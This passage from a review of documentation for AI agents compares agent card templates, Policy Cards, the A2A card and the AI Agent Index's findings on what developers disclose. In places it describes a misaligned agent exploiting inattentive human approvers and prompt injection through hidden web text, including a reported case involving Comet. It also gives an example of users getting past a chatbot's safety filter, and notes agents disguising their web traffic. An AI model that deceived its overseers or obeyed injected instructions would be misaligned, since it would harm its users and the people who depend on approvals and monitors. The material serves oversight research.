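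The draft report's most useful idea for documentation is to divide the writing among the companies involved. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the report, uses risk identification as an example. The model's provider maps broad pathways to harm, the record becomes more specific further down the chain, and the deployer fills in a form. For a purchasing agent, the model's provider might write that the model sometimes misreads numbers. The agent's builder would add that a misread price can lead straight to a payment, and the deployer would enter the account and the spending limit. Staes-Polet gives model providers particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources. But they can't know about a payment tool that somebody else added, so the other two entries would still be necessary.

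Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which came out in September 2025, is about monitoring rather than documentation. It proposes real-time monitors that either halt the agent or escalate to a person when they flag an anomaly. How much detection an agent needs depends on three things, which would also make good fields:

- *Stakes* are high if the agent can access sensitive personal or financial data, create legal liability or alter critical systems. Scheduling and summarizing are low-stakes examples.
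- *Reversibility* is poor for financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages. It is better in a sandbox.
- *Affordances* are what the agent's architecture allows. They are wide if it chooses and combines its own tools or keeps memory between sessions, and narrow if it follows a fixed workflow.

The purchasing agent scores badly on all three. The research assistant is harder to rate, because summarizing is low-stakes but the shared folder may hold sensitive documents. Listing what such an agent can read is more useful than recording only "low".

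A deployer that adopted this approach would also need to record what triggers an alert and whether the monitor then halts the agent or calls someone. Partnership on AI warns that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who receive the alerts. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that current agent frameworks don't consistently generate the records that companies need to monitor agents. Some deployers may therefore be unable to fill in these fields accurately.

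The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes a stricter rule for actions that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. A professional, such as a physician or compliance officer, would have to review and approve each action before the agent carries it out. To show compliance, a deployer would have to record the approval and the approver's qualifications. The rule would probably not cover a $16,800 paper order, unless the threshold for "large sums" is low.

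### Whether an approval means that someone reviewed the action

"The finance manager approves payments above $5,000" describes a step in a process, but a manager who gets forty requests a day may approve them without reading, as Shavit and colleagues warned. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping" and leave open how to prevent it. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could exploit a bored user to get risky actions approved.

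*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would technically comply with the AI Act's oversight rule but defeat its purpose. Kolt adds that relying too heavily on human oversight undermines the reason for using agents. He considers AI monitors promising, but people may trust the agents more because they are monitored, which would make a monitor's failure more damaging. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* instead proposes that people do more of the work before a run, by specifying what the agent may do, and inspect the results afterwards.

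These are arguments about reviewers rather than measurements of them. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study of 23 practitioners, but it is only loosely relevant because it tested whether people noticed ethical problems in a dataset. I wouldn't use evidence like this to estimate how often people approve a bad action.

Even a careful reviewer can catch only the mistakes that the approval screen makes visible. In the paper purchase, a screen based on the agent's own figures would show "400 boxes, $1,680", which looks cheap but not absurd to someone who doesn't know that a box costs about $40. If the screen also showed the supplier's price and unit, the manager could spot the mistake. The oversight field should therefore record what information the reviewer sees and where that information comes from.

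A deployer could also report how its reviewers perform. The share of requests they reject is easy to count but ambiguous, because a rate of 1% could mean a reliable agent or a careless reviewer. Planting known errors would be more informative. If the company slipped 20 faulty orders into the queue and the reviewer caught 12, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. The range is wide, and the reviewer might be more alert during a test, but the result is still much better evidence than the existence of an "approve" button. Partnership on AI has urged policymakers to gather evidence in sandboxes and testbeds before writing prescriptive rules, and these would be a good place to try such tests with real reviewers.

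## Agent card templates and policy cards, late 2025 to 2026

The AI Agent Index's card had 33 fields, but no specific prompt for which actions need approval, how long an approval lasts or what the reviewer sees. Several other templates appeared from September 2025 onwards. They suit different readers, which explains much of what each includes and omits.

Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy (2025) proposed a documentation standard for agents already in operation in *Agent Cards*. A workshop at MICAI 2025, the Mexican International Conference on Artificial Intelligence, accepted the paper. The template has 13 rows and comes with a small software package that loads a card from a file. Its main readers are the engineers who run an agent and the people who govern its use.

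Exgentic, an agent evaluation project, publishes a template on Hugging Face that is also called *Agent Cards* and names no individual authors. It is for people who compare benchmark results, since two agents can get the same score but differ greatly in cost and in how they fail.

Five employees of the software company Red Hat designed the Hazard-Aware System Card for organizations deciding whether to adopt an AI system and for the security teams that would look after it (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, *Blueprints of Trust*, 2025). The card covers AI systems generally, including agents.

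In *The Agentic Automation Canvas*, Lobentanzer (2026), a researcher at the Helmholtz Center in Munich, proposes a form that an agent's future users and its developers fill in together, ideally before anyone builds the agent.

| | MICAI Agent Cards | Exgentic Agent Cards | Hazard-Aware System Card | Agentic Automation Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | In operation | After evaluation | Every release | Planning, with later updates |
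| Tools | Type, purpose and what each one adds | Part of the Architecture section | Optional, under "agentic architecture" | Tools required for each task |
| Autonomy | No row, but the worked example has an entry | No section | No component | No section |
| Human oversight | Approvals, under Communication and Governance | No section | No component | Minutes of human oversight; who decides at each stage |
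| Logs | Metrics, trace IDs, alerts, data retention | No section | A history of hazards and fixes, but no activity log | No section |
| Testing reported | One worked example | None | Trial software and an invented scenario | The author's own projects, without results so far |

### Tools and approvals

The MICAI template has the most detailed prompt for tools, but the prompt doesn't cover each tool's permissions. The template's worked example is for TaxBot, an agent that helps accountants and taxpayers with tax questions, and it does include some permissions by labeling two of the agent's three tools "read-only".

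The example also covers autonomy better than the template does. TaxBot may draft an email to a client or open a case ticket on its own, but it needs approval to submit a tax return or change a client's profile. None of the template's 13 rows is about autonomy, so a writer who followed only those rows could leave out this list.

TaxBot's card also appears inconsistent. It lists a database of tax rules, a program that reads PDFs, and a read-only connection to a tax portal, none of which can submit a return. Either the card omits a tool that files returns, which would be its most important entry, or the approval rule covers something the agent can't do. Software could catch such mistakes if the template required the name of the tool that performs each listed action.

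Exgentic's card groups tools with planning, memory and error recovery. Error recovery is a useful addition to the 33-field card. For the purchasing agent that placed the same order six times overnight, the entry might have been "repeats the order until the supplier confirms it", which would have warned an attentive reader. The card also puts cost and failure data beside the benchmark scores. It leaves out approvals, which makes sense for a benchmark because no real money moves, but a company choosing an agent from these cards would have to find that information elsewhere.

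The Hazard-Aware System Card makes the agentic architecture optional, along with the hosting platform and the software that runs the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want vendors to be able to add detail without having to disclose intellectual property. The card requires an overview of the system's components and data flows, so a connection to a bank might appear there. But a vendor could probably satisfy this requirement with a diagram showing an arrow from "agent" to "external services". The card should require vendors to list an agent's tools and their permissions.

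### Oversight time, hazards and logs

Lobentanzer treats human oversight partly as a cost. The canvas records how many minutes people will spend overseeing each unit of work, and subtracts them from the time the agent is supposed to save. For a task that happens $V$ times a month, saves $s$ minutes each time and needs $h$ minutes of oversight, the net saving in hours is

$$B = \frac{V(s-h)}{60}$$

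Suppose the purchasing agent handles 300 orders a month and saves staff 12 minutes on each. If a manager spends four minutes checking each order, the company saves 40 hours a month. A projected saving of almost 59 hours would leave the manager only about 15 seconds per order. The canvas has no field for the quality of the review, but a reader could use the projected saving to spot a cursory review before anyone builds the agent.

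The canvas also records whether each dataset is open, restricted, confidential or highly restricted. Lobentanzer's main example is a chat interface to Open Targets, a drug discovery platform. He rates its risk as medium to high, particularly for questions that combine public evidence with partners' private data.

The Hazard-Aware System Card is largely about incidents, which the 33-field card left out. Each known hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, which combines an abbreviation for "AI Safety Hazard", the year and a running number. In an invented scenario, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company assigns the hazard an identifier, changes a safety filter and the chatbot's standing instructions, and publishes version 1.3 of the card, with the hazard and the fix in its changelog. A similar entry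 for the purchasing agent might be "treats a price per ream as a price per box; fixed in version 1.3", so a customer still using version 1.2 would know to upgrade.

No central body assigns these identifiers, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that vendors number their own hazards for now. They admit that IDs could overlap and cause confusion. Two companies could also give the same fault different numbers, which would defeat much of the purpose. To address the worry that a public list of hazards helps attackers, they propose publishing the general hazard while keeping the exact prompts and filter thresholds private.

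Activity logs get less attention. The MICAI template's monitoring row covers response time, computing use, error rate and trace IDs, which engineers need to keep a service running. All of these could have looked normal during the $16,800 paper purchase, and the row doesn't cover whether the log stores the pages the agent read. Sidhpurwala and colleagues criticize existing system cards for omitting logging and retention, but their own card has no logging component either.

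All four templates have had little testing. The Red Hat group showed that cards can be generated automatically by writing software that gathers information while engineers build a system and produces a card from it. Lobentanzer is using the canvas on several of his own projects and recording the expected benefits in advance so he can compare them with the results. This is a better design than most documentation proposals have, although he has a stake in the outcome. None of the four proposals reports whether two people would fill in the same card the same way, or whether a card helps readers make better decisions.

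### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules that a deployed agent must obey and evidence that it must produce. The rules are meant to constrain the agent, which even an accurate description doesn't do. Each card applies to one deployment and its jurisdiction, so two banks could run the same agent under different cards, and it would behave differently at each.

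A card has ten sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, links to governance frameworks, and references to other documents. The controls section contains rules that can allow an action, deny it, or require escalation to a person.

Mavračić's banking example covers an agent that makes payments in the UK. A bank might put one of its policies as "A supervisor must approve any payment of £1,000 or more to someone the customer hasn't paid before." The example card includes this as one of several conditions that trigger escalation:

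| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject (who acts) | `agent` |
| Action | `initiate_payment` |
| Resource (what it acts on) | `payment` |
| Condition | `first_time_payee == true AND amount >= 1000` |
| Effect | `require_escalation` |

The rule then goes through three stages, which Mavračić calls Declare, Do and Audit:

1. **Declare.** Before deployment, a program called a validator checks the card. It confirms that the rule has all its parts and a permitted effect, and that the evidence fields match those in the monitoring section. It also checks that the bank keeps logs at least as long as the interval between reviews, which are 90 days and 14 days here. The bank stores the card's version and hash so that it can detect later changes.
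2. **Do.** The agent tries to send £1,200 to a new payee. Software between the agent and the payment system evaluates the condition, finds that it is true, and holds the payment until a supervisor approves it. The log records which rule applied, the amount and a reference to the escalation.
3. **Audit.** An auditor's software replays the log against the card. If it finds a payment that met the condition but has no escalation reference, it counts a violation.

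Even this short rule has gaps. The logged fields that Mavračić names include the amount and the escalation reference, but not whether the payee was new. Unless the full card logs that too, the auditor's software can't recheck the condition. The target for violations is a rate of 0.01 over 30 days, so on 10,000 payment attempts the bank could break its own rules 100 times and still meet the target. Three kinds of breach, including a transfer to a sanctioned party, cause an automatic failure however rare they are, but a missing approval for a new payee isn't one of them.

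The rules can also leave gaps or conflict. The paper prints three payment rules, one for each effect. If the agent sends £500 to a new payee and every other check is clean, none of the three applies, because the "allow" rule covers only familiar payees and escalation starts at £1,000. If it sends £500 to a familiar payee from an unexpected location, the payment meets the conditions for both "allow" and "require escalation". The paper prints only selected rules, so the full card may cover both cases. But none of the validator's checks listed in the paper detects gaps or contradictions, so a card can pass validation and still leave it unclear what the agent should do.

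### What Policy Cards demonstrate so far

Mavračić provides a schema (a formal definition of what a valid card contains), a validator, and example cards that pass it. The examples cover banking, a medical triage assistant, and military drone planning. The triage card forbids the assistant from diagnosing or prescribing, and requires it to send any case with a warning sign to a clinician. Together, the examples are good evidence that one format can hold rules from very different fields.

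The paper doesn't report a live deployment or a measured violation rate, so it isn't evidence that the rules work in practice. Mavračić lists formal semantics and translation into the policy languages that existing enforcement software supports as future work. Cryptographic proofs, which could let an agent show that it had followed a rule without revealing customers' data, also need further development.

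The paper does not settle what enforces the card's rules. In some passages, separate software checks each action, while in others the agent reads the card and decides for itself whether it may proceed. The difference matters if hidden text on a website hijacks the agent, because the agent may then ignore its card, but a separate program that controls the payment system would still hold the payment. An entry on enforcement should therefore name the software that applies the rules.

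The canvas could supply a first draft of a Policy Card. Lobentanzer proposes turning risks with a high likelihood or critical impact into rules that deny an action or require escalation, and restrictions on datasets into rules about data. If the planners of the purchasing agent had rated "misreads a price" as likely, the draft might have required escalation for large orders. The conversion tool doesn't exist yet, and people would still have to decide how large an order must be to require escalation.

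### What governance staff asked for

Most of these templates reflect what their authors thought readers needed. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) instead draws on interviews with ten practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance.

| Measure | Rating by the 370 executives |
|---|---|
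| Safeguards that automatically block agents that violate policies | 80.2% "critical" or "highly critical" |
| Audit trails of an agent's logic and sources | 76.1% "critical" or "highly critical" |
| Human oversight of high-impact decisions | 40% "highly critical" |

The figure for human oversight looks low only because it excludes the executives who chose "critical". The gap between automatic safeguards and audit trails is about 15 people, which is too small to rank them reliably.

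Elsayed and Jones describe their method in a single sentence and don't include the survey questions or explain how they recruited people. Both work for Credo AI, and they conclude that governance platforms should generate agent cards automatically. They also credit the company's experts with informing the findings, so it's unclear how independent the interviews were. The study is useful for learning which problems practitioners describe, but the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

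Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory first, showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Some companies have thousands of agents, many of them built by employees without technical training using simple tools. The interviewees also wanted a card for each agent, with these fields:

- owner or deployer, and developer
- risk assessment
- the tools and other agents it interacts with
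- inputs, outputs and direct abilities
- expected behavior
- autonomy level, such as task-level, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous
- evidence of least privilege

Elsayed and Jones made a prototype card for a security monitoring agent but don't report testing it with readers. The practitioners also asked for maps of which agents depend on which others, records of what an agent did and with which permissions, and a way to stop an agent that drifts from its goal. One asked where the kill switch was in a chain of agents. The listed card fields don't cover the kill switch, although a reader would probably look for it first in an emergency.

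### Evidence of least privilege

Least privilege is an old principle in computer security that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. Evidence of least privilege is proof that a particular agent meets this standard. The practitioners wanted it because agents inside companies usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One interviewee in healthcare described an employee with access to patients' records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent, even though nobody has broken into anything and the agent may be working as its creator intended.

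Elsayed and Jones don't specify what would count as proof. For the purchasing agent, suppose the finance manager created it and it runs under her login:

| Access | Manager has it | Agent needs it | Agent used it last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stock database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place orders with suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay from the purchasing account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay from the payroll account | Yes | No | No |
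| Read employees' bank details | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows show excess access. An ordinary tools field wouldn't reveal it, because "pays suppliers" accurately describes what the agent does. The log wouldn't reveal it either, because it shows only that the agent hasn't accessed payroll so far. An attacker who hijacked the agent could access payroll.

Better evidence would be a list of permissions exported from the company's access system, with a reason for each. The company could also have the agent attempt a payroll payment in a test and record the refusal. The list and the test result can both go out of date when someone changes a permission, so the entry needs a date. A model card has no equivalent field.

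### The A2A Agent Card

The A2A Agent Card shares its name with several of these documents but has a different purpose. It is part of Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in April 2025 for agents that delegate work to one another. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes the card as a digital "business card". An agent publishes the file at a fixed web address, and another agent reads it to learn what work the first agent accepts and how to connect to it.

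Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists 14 fields, eight of which are required:

| Purpose | Required fields | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Name, description, version | Provider, icon address |
| Connecting to it | Supported interfaces, capabilities, default input formats, default output formats | None |
| Deciding what to send it | Skills | None |
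| Security | None | Security schemes, security requirements, signatures |
| Finding out more | None | Documentation address |

The card's "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its replies. A skill describes a job the agent can do, with tags and example requests. A purchasing agent's skill might be "order office supplies", which doesn't reveal that the agent has a payment tool. The card has no field for tools, autonomy, human oversight or logging.

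Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that the protocol deliberately treats the other agent as opaque. Its tools, memory, model and plans stay hidden, so companies' agents can work together without revealing how they are built. The protocol does include some controls. One agent can cancel a task it has sent to another, and a task can pause while it waits for further input or authorization. But the agent card doesn't identify a person who can approve or stop anything, and the party asking for a cancellation may be another agent.

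### Whether comparable frameworks existed

Staufer and colleagues state in the 2025 AI Agent Index that no comparable frameworks exist, which is wrong if it means that nobody had proposed a template for documenting agents. In January 2024, Chan and colleagues had already listed possible contents for an agent card, including tools, permissions and the ease of human oversight. The MICAI template followed in 2025, with a row for tools, as well as prompts for approvals and monitoring. The Hazard-Aware System Card and Policy Cards also appeared before the end of that year, though neither is a general description of an agent.

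The statement is easier to defend if "comparable" means comparable to model cards, which have an accepted format and thousands of completed examples. None of these templates has evidence of such use. The index also applied one set of fields to many products, whereas the MICAI project offers a single worked example. The canvas and the practitioner study date from 2026, so they don't contradict a description of 2025. It would have been more accurate to say that several frameworks existed but none had become a standard.

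### One template or several

By August 2026, at least seven different documents had been called an "agent card". They include the A2A file, the AI Agent Index's cards, Chan and colleagues' record for a single instance, the MICAI and Exgentic templates, the prototype by Elsayed and Jones, and one from *AGENT-O* (2026), a framework for healthcare agents. A procurement officer who asks three vendors for an agent card could get a list of web connections, a benchmark report and a description of safeguards, all of which would meet the request.

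A more serious problem is that the formats record the same fact in ways that don't convert easily. For example, the purchasing agent needs approval for payments above $5,000. In the style of TaxBot's card, this rule would be an item on a list of actions that need approval, and in a Policy Card it would be a condition and an effect. On Elsayed and Jones's card it might appear only as "semi-autonomous". Software could work out that grade from the list, but the conversion couldn't be reversed because the grade omits the $5,000 threshold.

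A single format wouldn't guarantee compatibility either. According to API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), a self-published report, 65 organizations publish an A2A Agent Card, but software that follows the standard can read the cards of only ten. Changes to the standard may be part of the reason. Ghumare notes that version 1.0, frozen in March 2026, replaced the card's single web address with a list of interfaces, and that an earlier version had already moved the file. Such changes cause fewer problems for documents that people read than for files that software reads, but those documents are harder to compare automatically.

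There are still good reasons for specialized templates. *AGENT-O* has entries for clinical context and health data, which a hospital needs but an office-supply company doesn't. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) is a security inventory of an agent's credentials, memory, approval gates and external actions. It lets reviewers compare two versions of an agent without seeing its prompts or confidential documents. A template broad enough for both purposes would have many blank fields, and people tend to fill in forms badly when many of the questions are irrelevant. Some of the formats are also used at different times, such as the canvas before development and a Policy Card during operation.

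A small shared core of fields with specialized additions seems better than one universal template or entirely separate ones. The core could cover the agent's version, its tools and their permissions, which actions need approval, who can stop it, and what the deployer logs. It should record these facts in enough detail that each template's grades can be derived from them. Some of the newer formats already work partly this way. *AgentRiskBOM* leaves the inventory of software components to existing formats, and *AGENT-O* aims to reuse established concepts instead of redefining them.

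The A2A Agent Card could link to this fuller description through its existing documentation address, so the protocol would need no new field. A supplier's software would read the card to connect to the purchasing agent, and a person at the supplier could follow the link to find out who approves the agent's orders. But the documentation address is optional, and a link to a marketing page would also be valid.

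## What 30 agent products disclosed at the end of 2025

In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues filled in the same 45 fields for 30 products, whereas most agent card templates have few completed examples. The index describes each product as it stood on 31 December 2025. They published it in February 2026 and revised the paper in May. Because the fields are the same for every product, readers can see which information developers tend to leave out.

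### Which products are in the index

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, which they found by querying AI research tools and checked against other lists. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls in a row without help, choose its own tools, be able to change things on a computer, and handle a range of tasks. It also had to show a sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The public had to be able to use it without software engineering.

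The 30 products are 12 chat applications with tools (such as ChatGPT Agent), five browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet) and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio). Devin, which had a card in the first index, was a candidate but isn't among the 30. Because the products and fields changed so much, comparing the totals in the two indexes can't show whether developers became more open.

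The 30 products come from 22 companies. OpenAI has five and Google three, so the disclosure practices of a few companies count more than once.

### How the researchers filled in the fields

Seven of the nine authors annotated the products, each covering one group of fields for all 30, which should make the entries in any one field fairly consistent. Another author then reviewed all 1,350 entries. The team found discrepancies in 37 of them and settled these by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search for primary sources and flag possible mistakes, which a person checked.

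The researchers used only public information, including what they could see in a product's interface, and ran no experiments. If an agent is listed as asking before it pays, its documentation or interface indicates this, but the researchers did not try to make it pay without asking.

An entry of "None found" means that the researchers found no public information about a feature, while "None" means they confirmed that the feature doesn't exist. For example, a developer whose sandboxing entry is "None found" may still isolate its agent but not have written about it. The first index didn't clearly distinguish the two. The new paper's overview chart uses one color for both, so the published total of entries without information may include some confirmed absences.

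Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% replied in some form, but only 4 of 30 made substantive comments. The response rate for the first index was 36%, which the researchers attribute to the academic groups in that index, who replied more often. The deadline just after the holidays probably also reduced replies. Developers therefore had little influence on most of the entries, and errors that only a developer would notice probably remain.

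### The new fields, and what they look like for Claude Code

Sixteen fields are new, 16 are adapted from the first index, and nine are unchanged. The remaining four record the reasons a product qualified, such as its search volume. The most useful changes concern how independently an agent acts, how its user can control it, and how it behaves towards websites and people outside the conversation.

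The table shows eight of these fields, with shortened entries from the AI Agent Index's page on *Claude Code*, which works in a terminal on the user's computer. Staufer and colleagues chose Claude Code as their sample because none of its entries is "None" or "None found", so it is unusually well documented.

| Field | What the researchers looked for | Entry for Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | A range on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues | L1 to L4, depending on the mode |
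| Approval requirements | Which actions need approval, whether one approval covers later actions, whether the user can revoke it | Running commands, editing files, reading files outside the starting folder |
| Execution traces | How users can see the agent's actions, and whether live or afterwards | A summary of its reasoning and a list of to-dos |
| Emergency stop | Ways to stop or abort the agent | The user can pause or stop it at any time |
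| Identification to people | Whether it tells people other than its user that it is an AI | Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to impersonate a human |
| Technical identification | Signatures, internet addresses or names by which a website can recognize it | Three published names for Claude's web traffic, but no fixed addresses |
| Web conduct | Whether it obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site lists pages that bots should avoid, and whether it evades anti-bot checks | Anthropic says its bots obey robots.txt and don't bypass CAPTCHAs; some site operators report otherwise |
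| Sandboxing | Where the agent runs and what contains it | It can write only to the starting folder and its subfolders; users can switch on further isolation |

The approval entry for Claude Code names specific actions, which is much better than "consequential actions", but it covers only the first of the three things the researchers looked for. A reader can't tell from it whether permission to run one command also covers the next. The autonomy entry mentions an auto-approve mode in which Claude Code takes several steps without asking, so someone who read only the approval entry would think the product was more cautious than it is in that mode.

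The stop field has a similar gap because it has no prompt for unfinished work. If a user interrupts Claude Code after it has changed three of seven files, for example, a developer could fill in the field without stating whether Claude Code restores those three.

The names listed under technical identification are "ClaudeBot", "Claude-User" and "Claude-SearchBot". They cover Claude's web activity generally, so they can't identify a single running copy of Claude Code, as Chan and colleagues wanted an instance ID to do. They may not cover everything Claude Code does online either, because it can write and run a program that downloads a web page, and that program can send any name.

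Four of the eight safety fields for Claude Code (risks evaluated, internal evaluations, third-party testing and benchmarks) refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the underlying model. That card is relevant because it has a section on agentic misuse and results from an attack benchmark for models that use tools. But users can choose other Claude models, and the Opus 4.5 results may not hold for them. Under the researchers' own instructions, tests of a model alone also don't count as tests of an agent unless properly contextualized.

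This may explain a contradiction in the paper. In the findings, Staufer and colleagues say four systems have an agent-specific system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they say only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated one, and they don't explain the difference. Claude Code belongs on the list only if a model's system card with a section on agents counts. If the card has to be about the agent as a whole, two is the better figure.

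### Where the information is missing

For 227 of the 1,350 entries, Staufer and colleagues found no information. More than half of these blanks are in the eight safety fields:

| Fields | Entries | No information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 1,350 | 227 | 16.8% |
| Eight on safety | 240 | 135 | 56.3% |
| The other 37 | 1,110 | 92 | 8.3% |

The last row is the first minus the second. On these figures, a safety entry is almost seven times as likely to be blank as any other entry. This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the 37 other fields include some that are hardly ever blank, such as the product's name and website. Without the four fields on selection and the eight on basic product facts, 750 entries would remain. Even if all 92 blanks were among those, only 12.3% would be blank, which is still far below the share for safety entries.

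The numbers have changed since February, when the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 blank entries. Browser agents then had the highest share of missing safety information (64%), just above enterprise agents (63%). In the revised paper, enterprise agents have the highest share at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. There are only five browser agents, so a few corrections can reverse the order, but the lower figure for chat agents seems more reliable.

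Staufer and colleagues also chart the blanks for each safety field:

| Safety field | Products with "None found", out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Third-party testing | 22 |
| Known incidents | 22 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
| Types of risk evaluated | 19 |
| Sandboxing | 17 |
| Capability benchmarks | 15 |
| Guardrails | 9 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability reporting | 8 |

These add up to 133 rather than 135, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. More importantly, a blank can mean different things in different rows. A blank for known incidents could mean that none occurred or that nobody looked for them. Without that row, about 54% of the safety information would still be missing.

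Twenty-one products have nothing under internal safety evaluations, and 25 disclose no internal safety results, presumably because four more entries only describe or mention testing. Third-party testing is harder to count. The researchers list three products with documented outside tests (Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). They don't include Claude Code, although its entry for that field cites an outside benchmark.

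### Logs, stop buttons and identification

The counts for the newer fields show which forms of control a buyer or a website can expect to read about:

| Subject | What developers documented | What was missing or worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Execution traces | 10 products show detailed actions with visible reasoning; 6 show only summarized reasoning | For many enterprise agents, it is unclear whether anyone can monitor individual runs |
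| Stop controls | 20 have a way to pause or stop | 4 act autonomously with no documented way to stop them |
| Sandboxing | 9 describe isolation | 17 have no information |
| Disclosure to people | 3 support watermarks on generated media | 21 have no documented default for disclosing that they are AI |
| Technical identification | 7 publish stable names and internet addresses | 6 imitate ordinary browser traffic |
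| Web conduct | 6 state that their crawlers obey robots.txt | 16 have no clear statement |

Stop controls are the best documented of these, but the figure of 20 includes some enterprise platforms where the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. On those platforms, an instance ID would still identify a faulty purchasing agent, but the company would have to stop all its other agents too.

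Users can see the traces, but these differ from an activity log that an investigator could use a month later. The index has no specific question about how long a developer keeps its records or who can read them. Twelve products either have no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit.

Approval practices vary by product type. Three coding tools ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products have a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. The browser agents' approach gives users fewer requests that they might approve without reading, but it depends more on the agent recognizing a risky step.

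ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the index that signs its web requests. OpenAI attaches a digital signature to each request, and the website checks it against a published key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature doesn't by itself show which user sent the agent or what they authorized. The six products that imitate a normal browser send the name of an ordinary version of Chrome and use home or local internet addresses. Their entries for technical identification count as filled in because the practice is documented.

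According to the AI Agent Index, 13 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of those disclose any safety evaluations of the agent itself. Perplexity's Comet, which runs at autonomy levels L4 to L5, has no published agent-specific evaluations, third-party testing or benchmark results. Security researchers found in 2025 that text on a malicious web page could make Comet carry out commands. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but no results for Comet.

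### Why one company often can't complete the card

OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. It could complete most of the card by itself, although it has little control over the websites and tools the agent interacts with. Most agents in the index, such as HubSpot Breeze, are less integrated.

Breeze lets businesses build agents for sales, support and similar work by filling in templates, with little or no programming. HubSpot supplies the templates and tools. Breeze automatically selects one of OpenAI's models to run the agent. The business writes the instructions, chooses what starts the agent, and decides which actions need approval. Suppose the company from the earlier examples builds a Breeze agent that updates its supplier records whenever a new price list arrives:

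| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How did the model perform in tests, and what are its known weaknesses? | OpenAI |
| Which model does the agent use, which tools are available, and what are the default approvals? | HubSpot |
| What starts the agent, which records can it change, and has anyone turned approvals off? | The company |
| How often does the finished agent save the wrong price? | Nobody, until someone tests this model, these tools and these settings together |

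HubSpot can't anticipate what every customer will build, and it may see only part of how they use it. The company can't inspect the model. An agent works at autonomy levels L1 to L3 while someone is designing it, but at L5 once a database change can start it automatically. Approval is on by default, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without it. HubSpot can document the default but not each customer's choice.

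For platforms like this, Staufer and colleagues annotated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. That is reasonable for judging what a product makes possible, but the L5 on Breeze's card may not describe any particular customer's agent. Our company would still need its own card for the agent it built.

Because of this division, some of the blanks for enterprise products are excusable. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms document guardrails that customers can set up but no sandboxing, and several leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI. For these, an entry like "set by the deployer" would be more accurate than "None found", and readers would know whom to ask. It would also suit the shared record that Staes-Polet described, in which each company fills in the part it knows about.

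Other omissions are harder to excuse. Breeze is one of the four products with no documented way to stop an agent that acts autonomously, even though a stop control would be part of the platform. HubSpot also reported that a firm called PacketLabs did penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, but gave no method or results. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists three security frameworks, including one from NIST and a list of the main risks of language model applications. Customers can learn from these which risks HubSpot says it considers, but not how a Breeze agent behaves when someone attacks it.

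### Is it safety-washing?

Staufer and colleagues argue that the pattern suggests "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which developers publish general safety and ethics frameworks but selectively disclose the evidence needed to assess the risk.

Fifteen of the 30 products refer to an AI safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but only five disclose internal safety results. Twenty-five have some documented compliance standard, but many of these standards are about data security. A business could reasonably want a data security certificate, but couldn't use it to determine whether the agent will follow instructions hidden in an email.

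Developers describe their products' features at length, as one would expect from marketing, but most publish few measurements of either capability or safety. Only nine of the 30 products have reported capability benchmarks and five have safety results, so the comparison between capability and safety disclosure is less convincing than it sounds.

The word "selective" also implies that developers have evidence and chose not to share it, which the index can't establish. A company with no results in the index may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or never tested it, which would be worse for safety. It may also have published results that the researchers missed, since they covered only sources in English and Mandarin. The University of Cambridge goes further than the paper when it describes developers as "withholding evidence", because a company that ran no tests has no evidence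 to withhold.

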